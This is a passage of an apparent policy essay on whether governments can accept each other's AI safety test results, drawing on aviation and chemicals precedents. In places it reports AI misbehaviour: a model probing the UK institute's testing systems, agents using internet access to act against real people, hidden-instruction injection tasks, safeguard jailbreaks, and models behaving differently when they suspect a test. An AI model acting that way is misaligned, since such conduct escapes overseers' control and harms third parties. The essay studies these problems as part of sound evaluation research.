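Authorities with similar rules can also miss the same problems. The FAA and EASA both let a manufacturer certify parts of an updated aircraft under older rules if the update doesn't affect those parts. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel, concluded that the FAA had followed this process but that the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. It recommended revising the process together with other countries, which use a harmonised approach. EASA could have followed its own version correctly and still missed the same problem.

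Regulators that have worked together for a long time can decide topic by topic how far to trust each other. The FAA and EASA audit samples of each other's approvals and can arrange to observe each other's internal audits. Each publishes a list of topics on which it isn't yet ready to rely fully on the other, and they are supposed to shorten the lists as they come to understand each other's methods. Building that understanding takes years, and AI institutes have existed only since 2023.

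A receiving regulator that has the full file can check a conclusion instead of taking it on trust. The MHRA gets the file at the start. EASA gets a package describing the design and how it complies with the rules, and has to justify asking for the underlying test reports. Reviewing only the package saves work but makes it harder to notice what the package leaves out. Even a complete file might not have let a foreign regulator check the 737 MAX properly, because Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS as a whole.

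The MHRA and EASA have both kept the power to refuse foreign approvals. This is the easiest condition to write into an agreement, but it is of little use unless the regulator has staff who can tell when to refuse. EASA could have refused the 737 MAX in 2017, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to have a reason. By 2020 it knew enough, and it kept the aircraft grounded for ten weeks after the FAA had cleared it.

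### Did deference fail or survive?

One can read the 737 MAX case as proof that an authority should not rely on a foreign safety judgment. EASA validated an unsafe aircraft after examining mainly the areas others had pointed it to. Its later review found serious faults, which suggests that more European scrutiny before 2017 might have helped. In January 2021, Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects but had "stopped this trend" and would build its own safety assessments, according to Air Freight News.

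Months after the MAX's approval, a new version of the EU-US procedures widened the range of approvals that needed no technical check by the importing authority, as Aviation Today (2017) reported.

But EASA's own checks failed too. In the original validation, its team had examined the wiring rules and how the aircraft would handle false airspeed readings, and the later review found serious problems with both. EASA had not simply deferred to the FAA on these points, so doing more of its own work might not have caught MCAS. The later review also had advantages that ordinary validations lack, including two accident investigations and 20 months to concentrate on one aircraft.

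Events since 2021 better fit the other reading, that reliance survived with closer checks. By April 2021, EASA had validated another version of the MAX. Under the current procedures, each authority must still use the other's work as much as possible and may not carry out technical checks of simple changes. But EASA now examines more for itself. For example, it says its list of concerns for American airliners now includes the rules on system safety.

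Ky warned that closer checks would delay certification, Travel Weekly reported. The FAA was also uneasy, and its head assured two members of Congress by letter that it was working with EASA to keep validation consistent with the agreement, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021). The quarrel seems to have passed. Near the end of his term, Ky told Flottau and Broderick in an interview (*Ky*) that the two agencies had become closer after difficult discussions. They had also agreed with Boeing on how to certify its next large airliner, the 777X.

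European scrutiny may also have improved the aircraft for everyone. In 2021 EASA got Boeing to agree to develop more reliable angle-of-attack data for the largest model, the MAX 10, and then to fit the improvement to MAX aircraft already flying. The FAA certified the MAX 10 with an enhanced angle-of-attack system on 20 October 2026, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Existing MAX aircraft must have similar protections by October 2029. The FAA was also applying a stricter American law passed in 2020, so it is hard to tell how much credit EASA deserves.

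## Joint tests by AI institutes: whether results can be compared

Regulators reading a foreign pesticide study can usually assume that another competent laboratory would have found much the same thing, but government AI institutes can't yet assume this about each other's tests. Since 2024, members of the Network have tested several models together to find out how much their results differ and why. They focused more on the methods than the scores, so the exercises are better evidence about testing than about whether the models were safe.

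### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results. Experts from the three institutes met weekly, and each team recorded its settings. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The institutes acknowledged at the time that the tests were probably too easy to separate the best models. Evaluators still face the problems that made the scores differ, although the scores themselves are now out of date.

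One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Even so, Singapore initially recorded 89.9% correct, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how much text the model could write. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because the software misses the answer or the limit cuts it off. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

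| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Prompting on SQuAD2.0 | Basic instructions, four examples | Basic instructions, no examples | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The 6.3 points that Singapore gained had nothing to do with the model's mathematical ability. A foreign government that received only the 89.9% figure could not have known this. The three teams found the problem because they had tested the same model and could read each other's logs.

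SQuAD2.0 tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, so the test also shows whether the model makes things up. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is how much of the model's answer is right and R (recall) is how much of the right answer it gave.

Here the teams prompted the model differently on purpose. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions for this particular test, and its score was more than nine points above the British one. Neither team had made a mistake. Several things differed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them raised the score. The margins of error were less than half a point, far smaller than the gap, because they covered only chance variation under one set of instructions and not the effect of choosing others.

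The American team also ran MMMLU, a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. Network members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages, with human and machine judges

They did so in the next exercise, in early 2025. Nine members took part, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated all or some of about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations and invasions of privacy, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran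 them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language judged the same answers.

On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English.

The machine judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often a model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning.

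In the Japanese results, reviewers rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers to prompts about crime, privacy and copyright. The machine judge rejected only 41, all of which the reviewers had also rejected. The model therefore scores about 80% with the reviewers and about 90% with the machine judge. The other model scores about 93% and 97%. Using the machine judge alone would have reduced the difference between the models from about 13 points to 7.5.

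Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. An English and a French reviewer read similar answers about disabling copyright protection and disagreed about whether they were detailed enough to be useful. The reviewers could also see which model had written an answer and the machine judge's verdict, which might have influenced them.

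National law also affected the scoring. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was legal and helping with it was acceptable. The same help would be a failure in a country where the copyright was still in force.

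Translation can also change a question. In English, one prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds more innocent. When a model's results differ between two languages, the gap may therefore partly reflect differences in the wording of the test.

More than 80% of the mismatches between verdicts on a model's English and non-English answers came from real differences in the answers rather than from the reviewers' subjectivity. But most languages had few reviewers, Telugu had only one, and the published results come from a single run in each language. Only Japan and Australia repeated the tests independently, in one language each, so the exercise is better evidence about scoring than about whether two institutes would get the same answers from a model.

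### Agents that use tools

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the same nine members took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a web page or file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were tasks where carelessness could cause harm, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

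The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. These numbers are hard to interpret because an agent passes some tasks by refusing and others by completing the task. In English, the agent failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of faults in the tools. The French institute therefore recommended a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

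An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. The smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on some tasks with hidden instructions. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it did so because it was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

This time the exercise used two machine judges, and the organisers kept the judges' verdicts separate from the reviewers' main worksheet. One judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. People also disagreed about what counted as harm. For example, they found it hard to agree on whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

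In the hacking tests, led by Britain, the institutes looked more closely at settings. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia used 119 puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text, for instance by breaking a code. Two models, labelled E and F, tried each puzzle ten times. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

Some changes made little difference, which is encouraging for comparing results. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect on success overall, partly because the agents worked around the missing tool. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hold back more capable models.

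Other choices mattered a lot:

- Choice of puzzles: in one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of an easier collection called Intercode and 11% of a harder one called Cybench. Two institutes could both report a score for "hacking ability" and mean quite different things.
- Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is: Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F was much less sensitive. An institute therefore can't correct for a different temperature with one standard adjustment.
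- Faults in the test environment: a keyword search found signs of these in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle named a file that didn't exist, and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both agents failed it every time.

Faults like these are worrying because they usually make a model look less capable than it is. A government that sees only the final score might mistake a low score caused by a broken internet connection for evidence that the model is safe.

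In most of these joint tests, one institute ran the test and others helped score it or changed its settings. Korea and Singapore came closer to a true comparison when they tested whether agents leak sensitive data in common tasks. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that they used the same scenarios but built their testing systems separately.

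### What the Network has agreed

Network members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss what they had learned, and in February 2026 they published a list of points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives eight:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work, at least in principle.
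- Choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Include estimates of uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

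The United States also announced the list, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, although its institute had not taken part in the language and agent exercises.

These eight principles are sensible but too general to make results match. The three teams in the 2024 pilot could have followed all of them and still reported scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 for the same model on the same reading test.

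Members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. They also left open what to prioritise when money and time are short, how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model, what information to share, and how flexible a report template should be. A system for accepting foreign data would need answers to the last two questions first, because a receiving government has to know what will be in the file.

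According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. This is good advice for domestic tests, but an institute that designs a test around its own government's decision may leave out what another government needs to know.

The Network's guidance on automated evaluations followed in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is far more specific than the February list, and much of it addresses faults found during the joint exercises.

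For example, it tells evaluators not to improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, because the prompts may then suit those questions especially well and make the score too high. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, then splitting the rest, with 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and 20% to 30% for the final test. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected, and compare a machine judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

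NAAIMES also says that evaluators should always score different models in the same way but may need to prompt them differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. This is a reasonable compromise, but two institutes can follow the guidance and still get different results, because NAAIMES mostly asks them to justify and record their settings rather than use particular ones.

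One recommendation is that evaluators compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. This is meant to detect when a company hosting the model has compressed it or configured it badly, which sometimes happens and makes the model perform worse. But the check could introduce a bias. Results that agree with the developer's will get less scrutiny, so mistakes that happen to match the developer's claims are more likely to go unnoticed.

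### Judgment inside the test data

Toxicologists also make choices that affect their data, such as how to measure harm to algae. The OECD settled the long argument over that choice before countries had to accept such data. AI evaluators still make many similar choices again for each test.

The earlier notation treated the test data, x, as something the testing jurisdiction simply hands over. For AI it is more accurate to write x(m, e, s), where m is the version of the model, e is the elicitation and s is the scoring method. A receiving jurisdiction that accepts only data then approves a model when

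R₂(x(m, e₁, s₁)) ≤ T₂.

Accepting the data therefore means accepting the foreign evaluators' elicitation, e₁, and scoring, s₁.

If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a hacking task, an evaluator could report that average or the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the attempts are independent. The average is more useful to a company that wants a dependable tool, but a government worried about criminals who can keep trying would learn more from the second figure. In the joint hacking tests, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so the choice of measure would have changed its score considerably.

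A receiving government that has the log of every attempt can calculate whichever figure it prefers and ask its own reviewers to judge the answers again. But it can't redo the elicitation from the logs. If the foreign institute never gave the agent a web browser, someone has to run the model again to find out what the agent would have done with one.

Cheating requires a different kind of judgment. In 2026 UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for models that cheated in capability tests, and warned that it had probably missed some cases. The institute had set up one hacking test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and this set off a security alert. Recording only that the model had failed the task would have left out the most important evidence about what it was willing and able to do.

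### How results go out of date

A chemical will have the same properties in ten years, so an old study of it may still be useful. Chemists have used samples of a 1970s pigment to answer new questions about an old cancer study. An AI institute can similarly keep a copy of a downloadable model. With a closed model, which runs only on a company's computers, the institute depends on the company to keep the tested version available.

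The company hosting a model can change how much text it can handle or how heavily it is compressed, even if the model itself stays the same. According to NAAIMES, such changes can be hard to detect from overall scores. A receiving jurisdiction would need to know that the model on sale is the one the foreign institute tested and that it runs in the same way.

New tools or prompts can also bring out abilities in an old model that earlier testers missed, so a finding that the model can't do something becomes less reliable with time. A sound finding that it can do something stays reliable longer, at least for the same version. A receiving government could reasonably set an expiry date for the negative finding and keep the positive one until the model or its safeguards change.

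Tests become outdated too. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can't distinguish between them. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect only prior exposure to them.

Sometimes an institute has to change its own test conditions. In August 2026 the British institute reported that agents in a hacking test had used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and, before resuming, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

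These precautions were sensible, but they make it harder to compare results over time. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model tested under the tighter controls might solve fewer tasks than an equally capable model tested before them, so anyone comparing the two scores would need to know about the change.

### When a model suspects a test

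A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Evaluators can sometimes see this suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before acting. Automated monitors often read the same reasoning, but they may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release model tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

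A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But if it does, the results of the test could be misleading. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The evaluator observes an overall rate of

qa + (1 − q)b.

In ordinary use the model may suspect a test much less often, so the relevant rate is closer to b. If q were 96%, for example, the test would provide plenty of data on a but very little on b.

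Suppose an institute sees no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the institute can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. If it does, only the other 40 runs show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the institute can be 95% confident only that the rate in that case is below about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing so. NAAIMES notes that measuring unspoken suspicion is an open research problem.

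A model that suspects it is being tested could behave worse as well as better. In the agent exercise, one model complied with a request to invent a person's details and apply for a social security number. It described the task as an exercise and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had treated the application as real. Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in English in which the larger model seemed to notice the simulation, and five for the smaller one.

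If a model suspects that it is being tested, this casts more doubt on its failures than on its successes, because it might have held back when it failed. If it writes a working attack, it has shown that it can, whatever it suspected.

A receiving government can't solve this problem by refusing foreign data and running its own test, because the model may suspect that it is being tested there too. A second test with different clues could still help. If the model is much less suspicious in the second test and behaves the same way, both results become more credible.

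### How AI testing compares with the chemicals system

Each part of Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) has some counterpart in AI testing, but all of the counterparts are weaker.

| Part of MAD | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | Network guidance, public tests and shared software | Evaluators still choose their own tests and settings |
| Quality rules for laboratories | Advice on logs, versions and checks | Voluntary |
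| Inspection | Joint exercises in which institutes read each other's code and logs | No inspectors and no regular visits |
| A fixed test item | A stored copy of a downloadable model | Companies can change closed models |
| A duty to accept data | Agreements to share findings | No institute has to accept another's results |

An OECD Test Guideline describes how to carry out one particular test, while the Network's guidance is closer to general advice on how to be careful with many tests. The nearest equivalent to a Test Guideline may be a public test together with the code that runs it, such as an American version of Cybench that was used in the British-led hacking exercise. Even then, evaluators would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the limits for their results to be comparable.

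Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) also covers who is responsible for what, while the Network's guidance says little about this. Outside evaluators have begun to address one part of the problem, their own independence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should recuse themselves. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also calls for qualified examiners, but governments have not agreed on what qualifications they would need.

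The joint exercises most resemble MAD in that participants check each other's work. The three teams in the 2024 pilot read each other's code and transcripts, and probably examined the results more closely than a GLP inspector examines most studies. But they did this only once, for a model that anyone could download, and the institutes all wanted to cooperate, whereas MAD's inspectors also visit laboratories that might have something to hide.

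AI testing most clearly lacks a duty to accept foreign results. According to UK AISI, the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to work together on best practice and share research findings. Neither institute has to use the other's findings in place of its own tests.

It would be premature now to impose a general duty to accept foreign test data. In 2024, such a duty could have obliged a government to accept Singapore's original score of 89.9%. However, OECD members did not wait for a perfect system. They agreed to accept each other's data eight years before they obliged themselves to inspect laboratories, although they had already agreed on test methods.

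Members of the Network could start by agreeing to accept results from multiple-choice tests on downloadable models, provided that the evaluator used agreed code and settings and kept the logs. The model would be fixed, the scoring would need little judgment, and another institute could repeat the test cheaply. But these are also among the tests that reveal least about danger. Governments are more worried about what an agent can do with tools over many hours, or how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and test results on those questions are the hardest to reproduce.

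### What a transferable test record would contain

For now, a receiving government has to decide case by case whether to accept a foreign result, so it needs a good record of the test. ISED recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Much of what follows comes from NAAIMES's advice, with several additions based on the joint exercises.

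- The purpose. The record should state which decision the test was meant to inform, what ability or behaviour it measured and what it left out.
- The model. This means the exact version, the company that hosted it, the dates of the test and whether safeguards were on. For a closed model, it should also include a commitment from the developer to keep that version available.
- The test. The receiving government needs the questions or tasks, the version of the code and any faults in the test environment. If some questions are secret, its officials need another way to check them.
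- The elicitation. Evaluators should list the prompts, tools, internet access, temperature and limits on text, along with the settings they rejected and how long they spent looking for better ones.
- The attempts. Full logs should cover every attempt that counts towards the result, including failures, so that others can recalculate the scores.
- The scoring. The record should contain the scoring rules, the verdicts of any machine judge and how often people disagreed with it in each language. It should also identify questions whose answers depend on national law.
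- Cheating and suspicion. Evaluators should report how they looked for each, how many cases they found and how they treated those cases in the results.
- The uncertainty. A margin of error should be accompanied by the range of scores under different reasonable prompts, because the second can be much larger.
- The expiry conditions. These would be changes that require a new test, such as an update to the model, a new tool or a much better method of elicitation.

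A full record of this kind would be long and need a summary for non-specialists, but the summary should accompany the evidence rather than replace it.

The receiving government should also be able to rerun some of the tasks on the same version of the model. Twenty or thirty well-chosen tasks would not reproduce the whole result, but they could reveal a broken tool, a different version of the model or a program that marks correct answers as wrong. If the results from the sample were very different from the original ones, officials could use the logs to find out why before deciding whether to accept the rest.

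## The United Kingdom and the United States: shared AI testing without a shared verdict

The British and American AI institutes began exchanging test results before the Network existed. In June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic disclosed this in a short document about the model. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes that document and guesses that the British testers had only shallow access, in which case they could easily have missed abilities that users would find later.

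Later that year, both institutes tested two models before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October, and o1, which OpenAI released in December. The governments called these joint tests, but each institute ran its own. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary of the first exercise, calls the tests "separate but complementary". The institutes worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, gave the companies their initial findings before release, and published one technical report per model, in which each score comes from a single institute.

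### Who tested what

Both institutes tested models on hacking and software development. The table shows each model's score, followed in brackets by the best score among the older models tested alongside it. In the hacking tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
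| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The British hacking tests used 47 tasks, 32 of them private. Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, and they let the institute imitate particular kinds of misuse. But a foreign government can't rerun them unless Britain shares them, whereas anyone can download the American puzzles.

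Only the American institute published results on biology, which came from multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say the model did much worse than human experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It roughly matched them on data tables, and did slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. None of the questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. The British institute said it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time" for either model. A third country worried about biological weapons therefore learned little about that risk from the two institutes' published results.

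The institutes came closest to a shared finding on Claude's safeguards, which both were able to break. The American institute used publicly known methods and, in most cases, got the model to answer requests it should have refused. The British institute used both public and private methods and routinely did the same. The official summary adds that people often disagree about what counts as a harmful request and that the two countries approach acceptable use differently, so the shared finding doesn't mean the institutes agreed on everything the safeguards should block.

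The two institutes' hacking results for o1 seem to conflict. The American institute found that o1 solved more puzzles than any older model, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. The British institute found that o1 did worse than the best older model at both levels. But the apprentice level had only 13 tasks, each worth almost eight points, so the ten-point gap there amounts to little more than one task. The British testers considered o1's performance within the margin of error of the best older models.

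The British figure also shows why it helps to have the full results. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the model's apprentice-level score as 46% in the opening summary but 36% in the detailed results. The official web summary also uses 36%. A foreign official who read only the report's opening summary would have thought that o1 had equalled the best older model.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* offers one overall conclusion, that o1 performed largely on par with the older models except for its extra ability in cryptography. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency helped by reading transcripts of the hacking attempts and commenting on how realistic the puzzles were. The published hacking results are mainly scores, so foreign readers learn little of what these specialists thought.

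### What the institutes said they had not established

Both technical reports begin with a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had made only a partial capability assessment, measuring a few abilities in a short time. They did not go on to assess the size and likelihood of the risks, which they wrote would require other information that they had not examined.

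The institutes also gave reasons to think their scores were too low. Users would have more time to find better techniques, and the institutes had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the institutes could only partly fix these problems. It also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes declined to make any claim about other versions of o1, and the British institute said it could not assess the upper limit of the model's hacking abilities.

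The institutes even warned against relying on the comparisons with older models, partly because a set of tools can suit one model better than another. Such a comparison might otherwise have been the easiest conclusion for a foreign government to use. A government that already allows several models could reason that a new one with the same abilities adds little risk. But it would need more confidence in the comparison than the institutes had, and would have to check that the new model's safeguards and price were also similar.

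The timing would have been a problem for any government that wanted to decide before the model went on sale. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later, on 18 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety report, mentions that the two institutes had tested the model but leaves out their results.

### Findings without a verdict

The disclaimers were consistent with British policy. When the UK AI Safety Institute said in February 2024 that it would not designate systems as "safe", it also said it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers. The institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, explained its reluctance more fully in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system, and said it could not turn test results into risk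 assessments without detailed risk modelling.

If an institute publishes findings without a verdict, other governments may have no official conclusion to accept. They can accept the test data, and perhaps the institute's view of what the model can do, but no official in the testing jurisdiction has stated R₁ or compared it with T₁. By contrast, American officials had certified the 737 MAX, so European aviation officials had a conclusion they could rely on, rightly or wrongly.

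Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided that Claude and o1 could go on sale. If a company releases a model after two public institutes have tested it, a foreign government might conclude that the institutes had cleared it. The government would then be adopting the company's judgment, not the institutes'. The institutes' disclaimers are useful partly because they make this mistake harder to make.

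Ministers may reach conclusions that they don't publish. UK AISI says its tests give governments a basis for deciding whether and how to intervene, and that it can't release all the results because many contain sensitive material. So the British government may have had an unpublished view on o1's risks in 2024. An ally could have asked ministers or security officials for that view privately, rather than reading it in an institute's report.

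An institute can warn that a model is dangerous even if it never declares any model safe. After Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in 2026, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, according to an essay from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Within a week, the institute warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Other governments could act on that warning without a formal verdict, for example by telling power companies to update their software quickly. If the institute had issued no warning, they could not have concluded that the model was safe.

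In *Early lessons*, the British institute also says it wants to decide in advance which test results would put a model over a capability threshold. Unlike a bare score, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would reflect some of the institute's judgment about risk, which other governments could then accept or reject.

### Which results to share with other institutes

Britain and the United States have information that most members of the Network lack, because the companies that build the leading models are mostly American and have given the two countries' institutes early access. At the Network's first meeting, members promised to share, "as appropriate", their domestic test results and how they interpret them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way to decide what is appropriate.

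Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, would ask whether the information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or cause harm. If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it with the whole Network. If the answer to either is yes, they should withhold it for now. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. Applied to the kinds of information that the institutes hold, this gives three groups:

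- Share by default: standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons on running an institute.
- Decide case by case: test results once the model is on sale, detailed testing methods, early research, risk estimates and forecasts of what future models will be able to do.
- Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally: test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

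The institutes withhold information partly because they depend on the companies' goodwill. If an institute passes on something a competitor could use, the company may stop cooperating, and in 2025 neither institute could do much about that. They also withhold information because it could leak. A criminal could use the same prompts and tools that bring out a dangerous ability in a test, and a hostile government can learn even from a bare result which line of research is promising.

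Thurnherr's reasons for sharing are also fairly practical. Agreement on testing methods would spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest standards. More institutes could contribute to research if they didn't have to start from nothing. But she warns against avoiding all duplication, because several institutes should check important results in a new field.

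The proposal is tentative, and Thurnherr says future work should divide its broad categories further. But if the institutes followed it, they would share standards and software much more freely than test data. Most of what a government needs to check a foreign result, such as the prompts, tools and logs, falls into the second group at best, and results from before a model's release fall into the third. A typical member of the Network would therefore get test data only after the model was on sale, if at all. It could still use the data to restrict the model or prepare for its effects, but not to decide whether to allow the model onto its market in the first place.

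Under Thurnherr's scheme, conclusions are not much easier to share than data. She puts risk estimates in the second group because an estimate that a model would be very useful for some attack might encourage someone to steal the model. She also thinks each jurisdiction may rightly want to set its own risk thresholds, though institutes could still agree on how likely a particular harm is.

### The American tests of 2026

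In May 2026 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, expanded its testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made agreements, and that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms.

The White House then set up a separate process. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that a planned executive order would give intelligence agencies, among others, a role in reviewing advanced models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order called for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and it said this would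 not become a licensing system.

The White House completed the framework in early August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that companies can decline to take part. The tests cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie reported in *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

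At least part of the American testing is secret. CEPA's essay mentions a "classified benchmarking process" that has been running since June and appears to belong to the same effort. The essay says that other governments don't want to depend on this process, and it gives no details of how the process works. But governments have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. The British institute has said that risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific ways to cause harm.

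### A conclusion without the data behind it

Suppose the government of Osprey's home country tests the model on real, unfixed flaws in the software that runs power stations. If it shared the tasks and logs, a leak would show attackers how to get in. The government might therefore tell an ally only that Osprey is too dangerous to release, or that the risk is acceptable. This would be the reverse of Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), because the ally would receive the conclusion without the data.

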